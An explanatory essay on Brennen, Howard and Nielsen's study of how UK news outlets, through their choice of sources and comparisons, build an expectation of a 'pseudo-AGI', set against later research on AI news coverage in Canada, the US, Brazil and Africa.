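# Brennen, Howard and Nielsen on "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" in UK news

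## What did the authors study, and what ideas did they start from?

*What to expect when you're expecting robots* is an academic article about how British news outlets present the future of artificial intelligence (AI). J. Scott Brennen, Philip N. Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen wrote it at the University of Oxford and published it in the journal *Journalism* in 2022. They argue that the outlets built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" (pseudo-AGI), a collection of separate AI technologies that together could solve nearly any problem.

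Brennen, a communication scholar, was a postdoctoral research fellow at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, directed by Nielsen, and at the Oxford Internet Institute, directed by Howard. Their work on AI news began with a short factsheet published in December 2018, *An Industry-Led Debate*, in which they measured who and what British AI stories were about. The later article complements it with a close reading of how news texts describe the future. The article could not be accessed on the journal's page, so this account relies on the abstract on Howard's website, the factsheet and later scholarship that describes the article.

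### Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The House of Lords Library (2023) gives speech recognition as an example and says such a system cannot adapt to a different task. A speech-to-text program cannot read an X-ray, however well it transcribes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some writers call "strong" AI, would be a single system able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Definitions of AGI vary, and researchers disagree about where the threshold lies.

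The AI products British journalists covered in 2018 were narrow. In 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee welcomed a run of recent advances in *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, but described the capabilities of AI systems as "currently narrow and specific".

The everyday word "AI" obscures the distinction. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019 and found no agreement among them on what AI is, or on whether anyone could define it. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) concluded that AI is better understood as a bundle of applications than as one technology. Newspaper readers see all these applications called "AI", so if they read that "AI" finds tumours and manages a power grid, they may naturally suppose that one technology does both.

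### The sociology of expectations

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen drew their theory from the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about a technology's future affect investment, policy and research in the present. Scholars of science and technology developed the field in the early 2000s. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed that researchers stop looking "into" the future, which means asking whether a forecast is correct, and start looking "at" it, which means asking who is making the forecast, to whom, and what they gain by it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

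Governments and companies also produce forecasts deliberately, through scenario exercises and expert panels, a practice known as foresight. Harro van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012) distinguished this formal work from the expectations that people produce and share informally, which are the proper subject of the sociology of expectations. News stories belong mostly to the informal kind, because they make many claims about what a technology will do but are not commissioned as forecasts.

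Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, explained two words that have special meanings in this literature. "Promise" usually means potential, as in "a promising drug", and nobody need have made a binding commitment, as they would with an ordinary promise. "Performative" describes a statement about the future that changes what people do now, whether or not it comes true. The philosophers who coined the term used it for statements that are themselves acts, such as "I promise to feed the cat", which is the act of promising. A performative expectation works more loosely, through the many people who hear it and adjust their plans.

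Brown and Michael borrowed van Lente's idea that technological promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Suppose a company announces that within five years its software will read hospital scans better than radiologists can. Newspapers report the announcement, and investors who want to get in early put money into the company and its rivals. University researchers see where the grants are going and rewrite their proposals around scan-reading. A health minister cites the coming software in a strategy document and, expecting it to do the work soon, puts off paying for new radiology training places. Even if the software never works, by the third year the promise could have led to a funded industry, a research field, a government policy and a shortage of radiologists that makes the software look more necessary than before.

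Real cases are messier, but there is support for the mechanism. Prainsack, summing up the field's findings in *The Roots of Neglect*, noted that expectations shape what gets funded and who gets hired. Galanos interviewed specialists in British AI at almost exactly the time of the Oxford factsheet. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funding, and some tailored their research proposals to the government's strategy. The specialists also worried that hype, or inflated claims about a technology, could harm their work by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. They were thus partly constrained by expectations that they were helping to raise.

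The theory allows for vivid forecasts that never come true. Brown and Michael insisted on separating representations of the future from actual events, and pointed out that the past is "littered with failed futures". They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, where the promise of a convenient supply of organs ran into disputes over tissue rejection and the danger of passing animal diseases to people. In clinical biotechnology more widely, failed expectations had badly damaged the credibility of professions and companies. An expectation can therefore do harm both by drawing money and effort towards the wrong thing and when it fails.

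Brown and Michael also proposed that people's expectations vary with how closely they are involved in producing the knowledge. Most journalists, and nearly all of their readers, are not closely involved and learn about a technology from what others tell them. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen focused their contribution on this secondhand communication. They write in their abstract that news media "shape, mediate, and amplify" expectations about AI, and so affect the influence those expectations can have.

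It is uncertain how far news does this. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, cautioned that audiences rarely adopt a news story's framing unchanged. Education, personal values and experience of the subject all affect how people respond. News and policymakers can influence each other. Elite newspapers can influence officials' reasoning, while public bodies and companies give journalists leads and information and can steer coverage through public relations. A study of news texts can identify the expectations presented to readers, but finding out which ones readers adopted would take surveys or experiments.

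### Critical discourse analysis

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen use critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for how their wording and choice of voices reflect and support power. An analyst using this method would see a large difference between "AI will transform hospitals" and "the company's chief executive hopes that hospitals will buy its software", even though both sentences could come from the same press conference. The first names no speaker, expresses no doubt and mentions no commercial interest. When many articles use the first form, the analyst has grounds for saying that they present one party's hope as a general fact.

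Reading of this kind can reveal a text's unstated assumptions, the comparisons it uses, and the people it treats as entitled to speak about the future, all of which a tally misses. It can also show that a way of talking recurs across outlets that disagree about much else. It is poor at establishing how common a pattern is, because the analyst chooses which passages to discuss and another might choose others.

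Scholars have argued over these weaknesses for decades. Breeze (2011), in *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics*, reviewed objections to the school's premises, its analytical methods, and its treatment of how readers respond to a text and how context affects its meaning. Breeze also discussed the complaint that practitioners concentrate on the negative. An analyst who looks for power at work in a newspaper article will probably find it. Carvalho, in *Media(ted) Discourse and Society*, credited the approach with much of the recent progress in the study of journalism, but thought its framework needed rethinking.

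*Critical discourse analysis and media studies* (2017), a chapter on the method's place in media research, describes how researchers often use discourse analysis to study the texts and political economy to explain the structures behind them, such as ownership and money, which help explain why journalists write as they do. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's factsheet included some material on these structures and some of the counting that close reading lacks.

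### The 2018 factsheet

The Reuters Institute published the factsheet on 13 December 2018, as part of a three-year Oxford programme on misinformation, science and media. It covers 760 articles about AI published from January to August 2018 by six outlets: the *Telegraph*, MailOnline together with the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, HuffPost UK, the BBC and the UK edition of the technology magazine *Wired*. The researchers picked these outlets to represent a range of political leanings, according to Wolfson College's *Making Robots Public* (2019), a notice for Brennen's Cambridge talk on this and two other empirical studies of AI news. The sample leaves out *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Sun*, so the figures don't describe the British press as a whole.

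The team coded each article for its news peg (the event that prompted the story, such as a product launch), the sources it drew on, and the themes it raised.

Nearly 60% of the news articles were prompted by a new product, an announcement or an initiative from industry. Outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, buyouts, investments and conferences. Industry accounted for 33% of the unique sources in the coverage, and most of these were chief executives or other senior managers. That was almost twice the share of academics and six times the share of government, which implies roughly 17% for academics and 5% to 6% for government. An Oxford Internet Institute press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the 33% as a share of articles, which is a different quantity because one article can quote several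 people. The figure here follows the factsheet's wording.

The technology entrepreneur Elon Musk was especially prominent, appearing in 12% of the articles. Galanos similarly observed that few AI specialists took part in public debate about the subject, and that influential people without technical expertise in it did much to spread the picture of AI as either a cure for many problems or a threat to humanity.

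The *Guardian* was the exception to the industry-led pattern. The factsheet also records 17 paid-for articles, which are advertisements in the form of journalism. This is a small number compared with 760, which suggests that most of the industry slant came from ordinary editorial decisions and little of it from paid-for articles.

A reporter can start from a product launch and still criticise the product, so a story prompted by industry news is not necessarily favourable to industry. Some tilt towards company news was also to be expected, since companies were building much of the AI in use. The case for a slant therefore depends on how the coverage portrayed AI, which is more a matter of judgement than of counting. Brennen and colleagues found that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI, and that it presented AI as a fitting solution to public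 problems with little acknowledgement of the debates about its effects. In their view, this made AI look like a private commercial concern and left a smaller role for public action. This framing is easy to connect to the choice of sources, because a chief executive with a product to sell will describe a problem as one the product can solve, while an official or a campaigner might describe it differently.

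Right-leaning outlets gave more prominence to economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets gave more to ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. The authors took this as a sign that AI was becoming politicised. But readers on the two sides were learning to worry about different topics, which is some way short of the open partisan conflict over a subject like immigration.

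Brennen offered a partial explanation for the dependence on industry: AI coverage developed while news organisations were under economic strain and cutting specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. The Oxford Internet Institute quoted this as background to the findings. The study did not test it, but it is plausible. A general reporter with an afternoon to write about machine learning has a press release and a company spokesperson, and may not know which academic to call for a second opinion. But a lack of specialists is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Wired* is a specialist technology magazine and the factsheet singles out the *Guardian*, not *Wired*, as the exception.

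### Which texts the article covers

The public record does not establish whether the 2022 article analyses the same 760 articles as the factsheet. Its title refers to UK news, but its abstract mentions only "news content" and gives no sample size, list of outlets or period. The article may draw on all of the factsheet's collection, part of it, or other material as well, so the factsheet's percentages cannot be treated as the article's findings.

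Explaining the design of their later study of American newspapers, Vicsek and colleagues cited the article as an example of earlier work that "only looked at texts about the future". This selection is reasonable for a study of expectations and can show how journalists talk about the future when they do, but it cannot show how much AI coverage is about the future, or whether readers met far more stories about what AI was already doing and failing to do. Vicsek and colleagues included articles about the past and present because these can also shape expectations, even without mentioning the future. For example, a report on severe difficulties with a current AI system that doesn't say how anyone might overcome them makes it harder for a reader to imagine the technology progressing.

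## How does news coverage create the expectation of a pseudo-AGI?

In *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen describe a persistent expectation in the news that AI will spread widely through society. They identify two ways outlets shape expectations about AI: choosing sources and offering comparisons. They argue that in these ways, outlets construct the expectation of a pseudo-AGI, "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem".

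The first step is the easiest to accept, because Brennen, Howard and Nielsen had already found in their factsheet that outlets regularly asserted that AI would influence areas across public life. But people don't necessarily expect a widespread technology to solve most of society's problems. Nobody expects that of plastic, for example, though it is in nearly every home and workplace. The two techniques are meant to explain how readers get from "AI will be everywhere" to "AI can solve nearly anything".

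The generality in a pseudo-AGI belongs to the whole collection of technologies, just as a large hospital can treat nearly any illness although no single doctor in it can. A reader could believe that AI will handle nearly any problem while knowing that each program does one job. AGI is a hypothetical single system that could do all those jobs, like one doctor who treats every illness. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) take the name "pseudo-AGI" as an allusion to AGI, and explain that coverage can create the expectation of a pseudo-AGI by overestimating what the technology can do and neglecting its costs and risks.

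The hospital comparison also helps explain the "pseudo". Hospital managers hire specialists to cover the known illnesses, and the staff refer patients to one another. Nobody has assembled the AI products in the news in this way. They come from different companies, and the success of one is weak evidence that another will work. A reader who concludes from AI products for many problems that there is, or soon will be, one for nearly any problem is guessing about all the problems for which nobody has built anything.

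Journalists can encourage this expectation without mentioning AGI. In *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser examined the terms used in US news from November 2020 to November 2023 and found that journalists typically wrote "AI" without specifying AGI or generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Kaiser argues that this leaves readers to rely on their own idea of AI, which decades of fiction have pushed towards AGI, and lets technology companies define the word to their benefit. Kaiser based the claim about readers on a count of words and did not test what readers had in mind.

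Kaiser's readers imagine one humanlike machine, whereas a pseudo-AGI is many machines. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice because the stories call every system "AI". In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen quotes David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, who complained to the BBC that the media think of AI "as a single entity".

### Choosing sources

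Reporters rely on sources for forecasts. The people who know most about an unreleased product usually work for the company developing it, and quoting them is normal reporting. But they also have the most to gain from an optimistic forecast, and people who expect the product to fail seldom approach the press. Unless the reporter looks for a second opinion, the company's forecast appears in the story unchallenged.

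*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* provides an independent illustration. The checklist is based on more than 50 articles from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times* and the technology sites TechCrunch and VentureBeat. One pitfall is treating company spokespeople, or the researchers who built a tool, as neutral parties. Another is reusing the wording of a company's publicity instead of explaining how the tool works.

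The checklist's first example is a 1,500-word *New York Times* feature from December 2019 about Bakpax, an educational technology product. Nearly all the article's sources were company spokespeople. It exaggerated the role of AI and played down the teachers who kept the system running by writing and digitising assignments. It also left out the long record of educational products that were promoted as revolutionary and then failed. A teacher or a historian of classroom technology could have told the reporter how such products usually fare. Bakpax shut down in May 2022, although this does not prove the article wrong, since companies close for many reasons.

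A study of American newspapers by Vicsek and colleagues also provides some statistical support. Articles quoting only people invested in an AI product were almost four times as likely to forecast improvement as articles quoting only outsiders. This is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a reporter who has already decided on an upbeat story may seek out upbeat sources.

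### Offering comparisons

The abstract does not specify which comparisons Brennen, Howard and Nielsen mean. News stories often compare AI with human experts and with past industrial revolutions.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a program "beats doctors" at finding tumours in scans. The test covered only that task, but readers know that doctors also take a patient's history, notice when something else is wrong, decide whether treatment is worth the risk and answer for their mistakes. The comparison encourages readers to credit the program with some of that breadth, so even an accurate report of a narrow result can give an impression of general ability.

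In *The AI doctor will see you now*, Bunz and Braghieri (2022) measured how common such comparisons are in medical news. They searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Guardian* for coverage of AI in medicine from 1980 to October 2019, and read the 171 articles published from 2015 onwards. Of these, 47 showed AI replacing the doctor, 49 showed it outperforming the doctor and 42 showed it being a person. In all, 38% of the articles did at least one of these things and 16% did all three.

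The other 62% of articles used none of the three framings, so the "AI doctor" was common in this coverage but not typical. Almost half of the *Wall Street Journal* articles used at least one framing, compared with 31% in the *Telegraph* and 29% in the *Guardian*, the factsheet's two British papers. Using one of these framings is not always a fault, because a program may really have outperformed doctors on the task in question.

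The older articles in the study show more clearly how the comparison works. In the 1990s the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Computer 'Brain' Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Heart Attack Patients". Researchers had tried the program on 331 people with chest pain at one San Diego emergency department. It detected heart attacks better than the physicians did, but the researchers concluded only that it "may be a valuable aid". The headline presented the program as a rival to doctors rather than a tool that leaves them in charge.

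In 2001, surgeons in New York removed a gall bladder from a patient in Strasbourg by remote control. The *Telegraph* quoted the team's leader calling it "computer-assisted surgery", but later in the same article wrote that the robot had introduced a tube into the patient's abdomen, as though it were operating by itself.

*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* also objects that comparing AI with human skills hides the fact that the tools work only in a narrow range of settings. One of its examples is a September 2019 CNN article headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind the story had found that fewer than 1% of papers on AI tools followed robust reporting practices, and an expert quoted at the end of the article stressed that this was the study's real message. The *Guardian* also led with the comparison rather than the warning,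 covering what appears to be the same study under the headline "AI equal with human experts in medical diagnosis, study finds".

A writer who likens AI to electricity implies that AI will be useful nearly everywhere, without having to name a single product, because electricity proved useful in lighting, manufacturing, transport and communication. Readers also know that electrification succeeded, so the comparison makes AI's success seem certain and its current failures seem like early problems. The checklist calls such historical comparisons "a great marketing tactic" and objects when journalists adopt them without evidence. But a comparison with the industrial revolution may also remind readers of dangerous factories and ruined trades, and they may then expect great change from AI without expecting it to solve many problems.

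The two techniques often appear in a single quotation. In the early 2010s the *Guardian* interviewed Peter Diamandis, the head of XPRIZE, an organisation that runs technology competitions. Diamandis imagined a future heart patient who refuses a human surgeon and asks for "the robot that's done it 1,000 times perfectly". His remark is both a forecast by a technology enthusiast and a comparison of a robot with a human expert.

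### Four narrow stories

Some stories that Brennen, Howard and Nielsen quote in the factsheet can illustrate how separate claims add up to a pseudo-AGI, although this illustration does not come from the 2022 article. The stories present AI as an answer to cancer, road rage, doubts about an outfit and, in the form of a coffee-carrying drone, tiredness at the office.

Each claim is narrow or describes something that was only planned. A program that recognises signs of cancer can't identify angry drivers, and neither ability would help it with clothes. BBC News' *Coffee delivery drone patented by IBM* reported that the drone, which existed only as a patent, would use blood pressure, pupil dilation and facial expressions to judge whether workers were drowsy, then lower a drink to them on a string. The BBC cautioned that companies often patent products they don't intend to sell soon, and that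 IBM had not said whether it would make this one.

Even in such a light story, the choice of source affected what readers learned. The BBC, which did not quote the patent's lead inventor, Thomas Erickson, told readers that the drone might never be built. *Fortune* (2018) reported this too, but added that Erickson doubted the technology the drone was supposed to showcase. He was a sceptic of AI on its own and expected more significant advances from tapping the intelligence "distributed among humans".

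A reader may come across all four stories over a few months. A person who could deal with cancer, bad temper, bad taste and tiredness would need medical training, psychological insight, an eye for fashion and unusual concern for colleagues. No story attributes all these abilities to one system, but they all use the same word, "AI", for what solves the problem. The problems have so little in common that the reader would find it hard to think of one that AI would not suit. If a minister then proposes AI to cut hospital waiting lists, the idea may seem reasonable before anyone has described a product that could do it.

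*Fortune* treated the coffee drone as a joke, referring to "drone overlords", and a reader who laughed at it might have thought less of AI in general rather than expecting more of it.

### Warnings that AI will take over

British coverage also contained a good deal of fear. Elon Musk's warnings of AI taking over appear in 88 of the factsheet's 760 articles, over half of them in MailOnline. Musk was one of several famous people issuing such warnings. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, examined how prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018 presented AI as an existential threat, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

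Like the promise to cure cancer, these pessimistic warnings presuppose that AI is, or will become, enormously capable, since a machine that cannot cope outside one task could not conquer humanity. A reader could therefore reject Musk's pessimism and still conclude that AI is powerful enough to do almost anything. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen do not draw this inference from the coverage in their abstract, but Bunz and Braghieri come close to it. They discuss a *Telegraph* article in which the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, and they treat his warning as taking the idea of AI outperforming doctors one step further.

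The inference has limits, because Musk and Hawking were worried about a future system, and someone can fear that system while thinking poorly of today's. They also feared something closer to true AGI, or beyond it, than to a collection of narrow tools. Their warnings could support the expectation of a pseudo-AGI only if readers failed to separate such a system from a collection of tools, which is more likely when everything is called "AI". Many other criticisms of AI don't assume that it is very capable. For example, a complaint that a recruitment program discriminates against women is a complaint that it works badly. A *Guardian* reader who saw more of these stories got a different picture of AI from a MailOnline reader who saw more of Musk. None of this is evidence for or against the takeover warnings themselves.

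### From the coverage to its readers

"Constructing an expectation" can mean either that news articles, taken together, imply that AI will solve nearly any problem, or that readers come to believe this. Close reading of the articles can support the first claim but not the second.

The gap between the two is especially wide for a pseudo-AGI, because the expectation arises from many stories at once. Researchers who collect hundreds of articles from six outlets see the whole range of promised uses side by side, but hardly anyone else does. The factsheet's 760 articles, from six outlets over eight months, come to about one article per outlet every two days, and even a loyal reader will have skipped many of them. That range may therefore have been clearer to the researchers than to the public. However, some articles make sweeping claims about AI's influence by themselves, and a reader needs only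 a few of those to form the expectation.

Ordinary news judgement could also produce much of the same pattern. Editors want something new, so they publish stories about AI entering another field but rarely stories about what it still cannot do. Over a year, a newspaper would report many successes in unrelated fields, even if its reporters chose their sources carefully and avoided grand comparisons. The two techniques may then strengthen an impression that the selection of stories had already created.

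Bunz and Braghieri left readers' reactions to later research, though they cite work in robotics which found that people expect more of a machine they see as humanlike. That finding helps to explain the effect of a single "AI doctor" story, but not how people combine stories about different machines. An experiment could test whether the shared word "AI" affects this. One group would read several stories about systems with narrow uses, all called "AI", and another would read the same stories with each system named for its job, such as "tumour-detection software". A third group would read no stories, since films and advertising may already have led people to expect a universal problem-solver. All three groups would then judge how likely AI is to solve a problem that none of the stories mentioned.

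## Do later studies of AI news agree?

Later researchers mostly agree with Brennen, Howard and Nielsen that companies, and experts with a stake in AI, influence news about it. They disagree about how much the coverage exaggerates. None of the researchers discussed here set out to test whether news creates the expectation of a pseudo-AGI, so each study bears on only part of the argument.

Research from those years commonly found that coverage was optimistic. CAIS, a German research institute, summarised studies from around the world in its *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*. It reported that AI was a niche topic in the news until the mid-2010s, that attention then rose sharply, and that the tone was generally positive and focused on benefits. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed much of the same literature and reached a similar view,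 though they noted that coverage had become slightly more negative over time. They pointed out that several of the largest studies drew mainly on the *New York Times*, so the agreement is less impressive than it would seem from the number of studies.

### Companies and their experts

Canadian research most closely supports the finding on the choice of sources. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, examined newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who had covered AI. Reporters repeatedly turned to the same few enthusiasts, most of them computer scientists. They named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the research institute Mila, nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic, Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions, and social scientists hardly appeared.

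The same three researchers explained how this happens in a longer article, *Freezing out* (2023). They sorted the coverage of five major newspapers with topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They concluded that routine dealings between journalists, experts, entrepreneurs and governments "freeze out" controversy, so newspapers present issues as settled when they are still actively disputed in research and policy.

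The Canadian findings suggest that quoting more academics would not necessarily have balanced the British coverage. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's factsheet separated academics from industry, but many of Canada's leading AI scientists were also entrepreneurs or held posts in organisations that promoted AI, and they had spent their careers on the technology. A professor's title is therefore weak evidence of independence. A stake in AI does not make an expert's forecast wrong or guarantee optimism. Bengio, for example, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

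Vicsek and colleagues found the same problem in the United States. They recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, regardless of whether they worked for a company or a university. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted only outsiders or nobody.

In Brazil, Hernandes and Corsi applied topic modelling to 3,560 articles that 13 popular online outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. The largest topic, with 1,089 articles, was the use of AI at work. Another 632 covered new products and explained how to use them. Of the 20 names that appeared most often, 15 were linked to big technology companies. Coverage also followed company events. On the busiest day, 13 July 2023, 19 of the 53 articles were about the launch of Google's chatbot Bard in Brazil.

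The prominence of companies looks well supported, but the ranking of topics is less certain. When Hernandes and Corsi repeated the analysis with a different topic-modelling program, society became the largest topic, with 944 articles, ahead of products with 647 and the economy with 556. The society group included elections, deepfakes (realistic fake images), regulation and healthcare. The second program also left about 1,000 articles outside its named topics. Brazilian outlets clearly wrote a lot about products and work, but whether those subjects dominated depends partly on the software.

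*AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) covers online news from 26 African countries between June 2022 and December 2023. The researchers searched for headlines containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence". South Africa and Nigeria supplied 73% of the results, so the researchers took at most 100 articles from each of the countries with the most coverage, which left 724 articles in total. They recorded each article's section and author, counted the most common words, and read the articles to identify the values and fears they appealed to.

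Outlets placed 36% of the articles in technology sections and 19% in business. Press releases made up 9%, and let companies reach readers more directly than ordinary reporting does. Words such as "tools" and "solutions" were prominent, and optimistic articles said AI would improve farming, small business and healthcare. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argue that scattered promises like these add up to a pseudo-AGI.

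Nkoala and colleagues also state that Western authors dominated the coverage, but by their own figures, African journalists, outlets and content creators wrote 29% of the articles and Western outlets and journalists wrote 26%. The French news agency AFP was the largest single contributor, with 15%. Western authors did not always promote AI, however. A Ghanaian site published one AFP story under the headline "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics".

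### A cautious year in American newspapers

Vicsek and colleagues most directly challenge the view that the press is over-excited about AI. Trained coders read 208 articles with AI as a central topic from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. Grandiose claims were rare, and disappointment was more common. For example, a *New York Times* piece on IBM's Watson system, once a symbol of AI's promise, included the line "the grand visions of the past are gone".

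The grandiose claims that did appear usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people in industry with a stake in the product. This supports Brennen, Howard and Nielsen on the influence of sources, but journalists can resist that influence. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 21% still emphasised drawbacks, because the reporters added their own criticism. The share was 38% at the *New York Times* and 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

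About 90% of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' study concentrated on the present, whereas Brennen, Howard and Nielsen chose texts about the future. This difference in selection could change how optimistic the coverage appears. If Vicsek and colleagues had kept only the articles that compared AI's present with its future, they would have had about 85 of the 208, and the vast majority of those forecast improvement in at least some respects. They could have concluded that American newspapers were optimistic about AI. But among articles from the same newspapers and year that dealt only with the present, 48% emphasised costs and 39% benefits.

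The choice of texts could therefore have made British coverage look more hopeful than it was overall. This is less of a problem for the narrower claim that journalists are generous to AI when they write about its future, and the American figures support that claim.

The American articles also provide evidence about the breadth of a pseudo-AGI, meaning its supposed ability to solve nearly anything. Vicsek and colleagues found economic benefits in 29% of them, improvements to human life and well-being in 25%, medical benefits in 16% and environmental benefits in 8%. Readers were thus told, without grandiose language, that AI could help with quite different problems. But 53% of the articles also mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, which would have made such a broad ability harder to believe in.

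### Inevitability and danger

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their work, journalists at all three papers treated the arrival of AI as unavoidable and its course as uncertain. Magalhães and Smit call this "open-ended technological inevitability". The journalists portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as rivals in a struggle over what AI would become.

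Their finding agrees with one part of the British argument, since Brennen, Howard and Nielsen also found an expectation that AI would spread throughout society. It conflicts with another part, because a reader who thinks that AI is coming whatever anyone does, with results nobody can foresee, does not expect it to solve nearly every problem. The comparisons differed too, as journalists at all three papers likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, which suggest great power but not a solution. Magalhães still criticised the press, arguing that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists had served the interests of the big technology companies.

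Comparisons between AI and people were also common. In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) combined topic modelling with critical discourse analysis, which the British article also used. They examined 836 English-language articles from October 2019 to July 2024, including some from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and *The Times*, and 826 Spanish-language articles from December 2020 to July 2024. One of their six main narratives, which they call "AI versus human", was about equally prominent in both languages. It includes threats to humanity and comparisons between AI and human intelligence, often put as questions, such as whether a computer could devise a theory of everything.

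This supports Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's claim that comparisons appear regularly in AI news, though some writers used them to play down AI. In the *New York Times*, the linguist Noam Chomsky compared ChatGPT with the human mind to argue that such programs lacked distinctively human faculties.

Danger became more prominent in news coverage of AI after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after the launch by 18 heavily visited free news sites, five of them British. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labelled each sentence that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

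Two annotators then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, while the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The sample included only sentences about danger, so these percentages don't show that most AI news had become alarming. Much of the increase came from specific misuses such as fraud, and some from threats that the articles left vague.

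Roe and Perkins analysed 671 UK headlines published between January and May 2023, and Vicsek and colleagues cite their work among studies suggesting that concerns and risks had gained emphasis. Hernandes and Corsi describe research on British headlines as finding a sensational tone that swung between optimism about AI's solutions and warnings of systemic danger. Headlines are a poor guide to whole articles, since editors write them to attract attention and qualifications usually come further down, but many people read only the headline.

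Most of the AI risks reported in the news were more ordinary than human extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found such effects in 16,312 of 42,853 articles, or about 38%. Societal risks were the most common of their six categories, and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Coverage of ordinary harms does less than warnings of catastrophe to support the expectation of a pseudo-AGI.

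### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between countries. The Canadian government had committed more than $1 billion to AI and presented it as a national strength, so journalists had a steady supply of enthusiastic official statements. In Brazil, the electoral court's new rules on AI prompted much of the critical coverage. Paganoni and Becerra found that stories about corporate investment and competition were prominent in English and had no direct counterpart in Spanish. A finding about British newspapers could therefore be correct without applying elsewhere.

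Even within one country, whether coverage appears critical or favourable can depend on which newspapers a study samples. Vicsek and colleagues found that costs outweighed benefits in half of the *Washington Post* articles they coded, while benefits outweighed costs in 58% of those from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half of the sample.

The dates of the studies matter at least as much. In the three American newspapers, the number of AI articles began rising around 2016, peaked in 2019, fell for a few years and surged in 2023. The British factsheet covers the first eight months of 2018, when the number was rising. Vicsek and colleagues chose a year during the decline, 2021–22, after several well-known products had disappointed. Both findings could be right for their own periods, but neither predicts what journalists wrote once ChatGPT was in public use.

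The researchers also mean different things by "hype". Vicsek and colleagues require both extravagantly positive language and rising media attention. Nkoala and colleagues count excessive pessimism as well as excessive optimism, and argue that even neutral explanatory articles contribute to hype by driving interest in AI. Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, include a flurry of attention and promotion in their definition. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, treats hype as a system embedded in journalistic habits, working conditions and the rhetoric of the technology industry.

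If a headline announced that AI would destroy half of all office jobs within five years, Nkoala and colleagues could count it as hype. Vicsek and colleagues would not, because it promises nothing good, although they suggest that future researchers should also study "doomsday hype". They would record hype language in a headline promising that AI would revolutionise farming, but would call the period one of hype only if coverage was also growing. Researchers who take the systemic view could conclude very little from a single headline, and would want to know who supplied the story and why the editor ran it.

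Under the broadest definition, optimistic, pessimistic and neutral articles all contribute to hype. It is hard to imagine coverage that would not, so finding hype in African news is weak evidence that journalists there exaggerated. The narrow definition could miss a pseudo-AGI, since sober reports about many separate products could create the expectation of one without any coder marking them as hype. A finding that coverage was restrained therefore weakens the British argument without refuting it.

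### What readers take from the coverage

Hernandes and Corsi compared the share of American and Brazilian news articles that mentioned AI with the volume of Google searches for it, and found that the two rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. The correlations don't establish which came first. News may have prompted searches, editors may have responded to what people were searching for, or a launch such as ChatGPT's may have prompted both. Searches also show only that people were curious about AI, not how much they expected from it.

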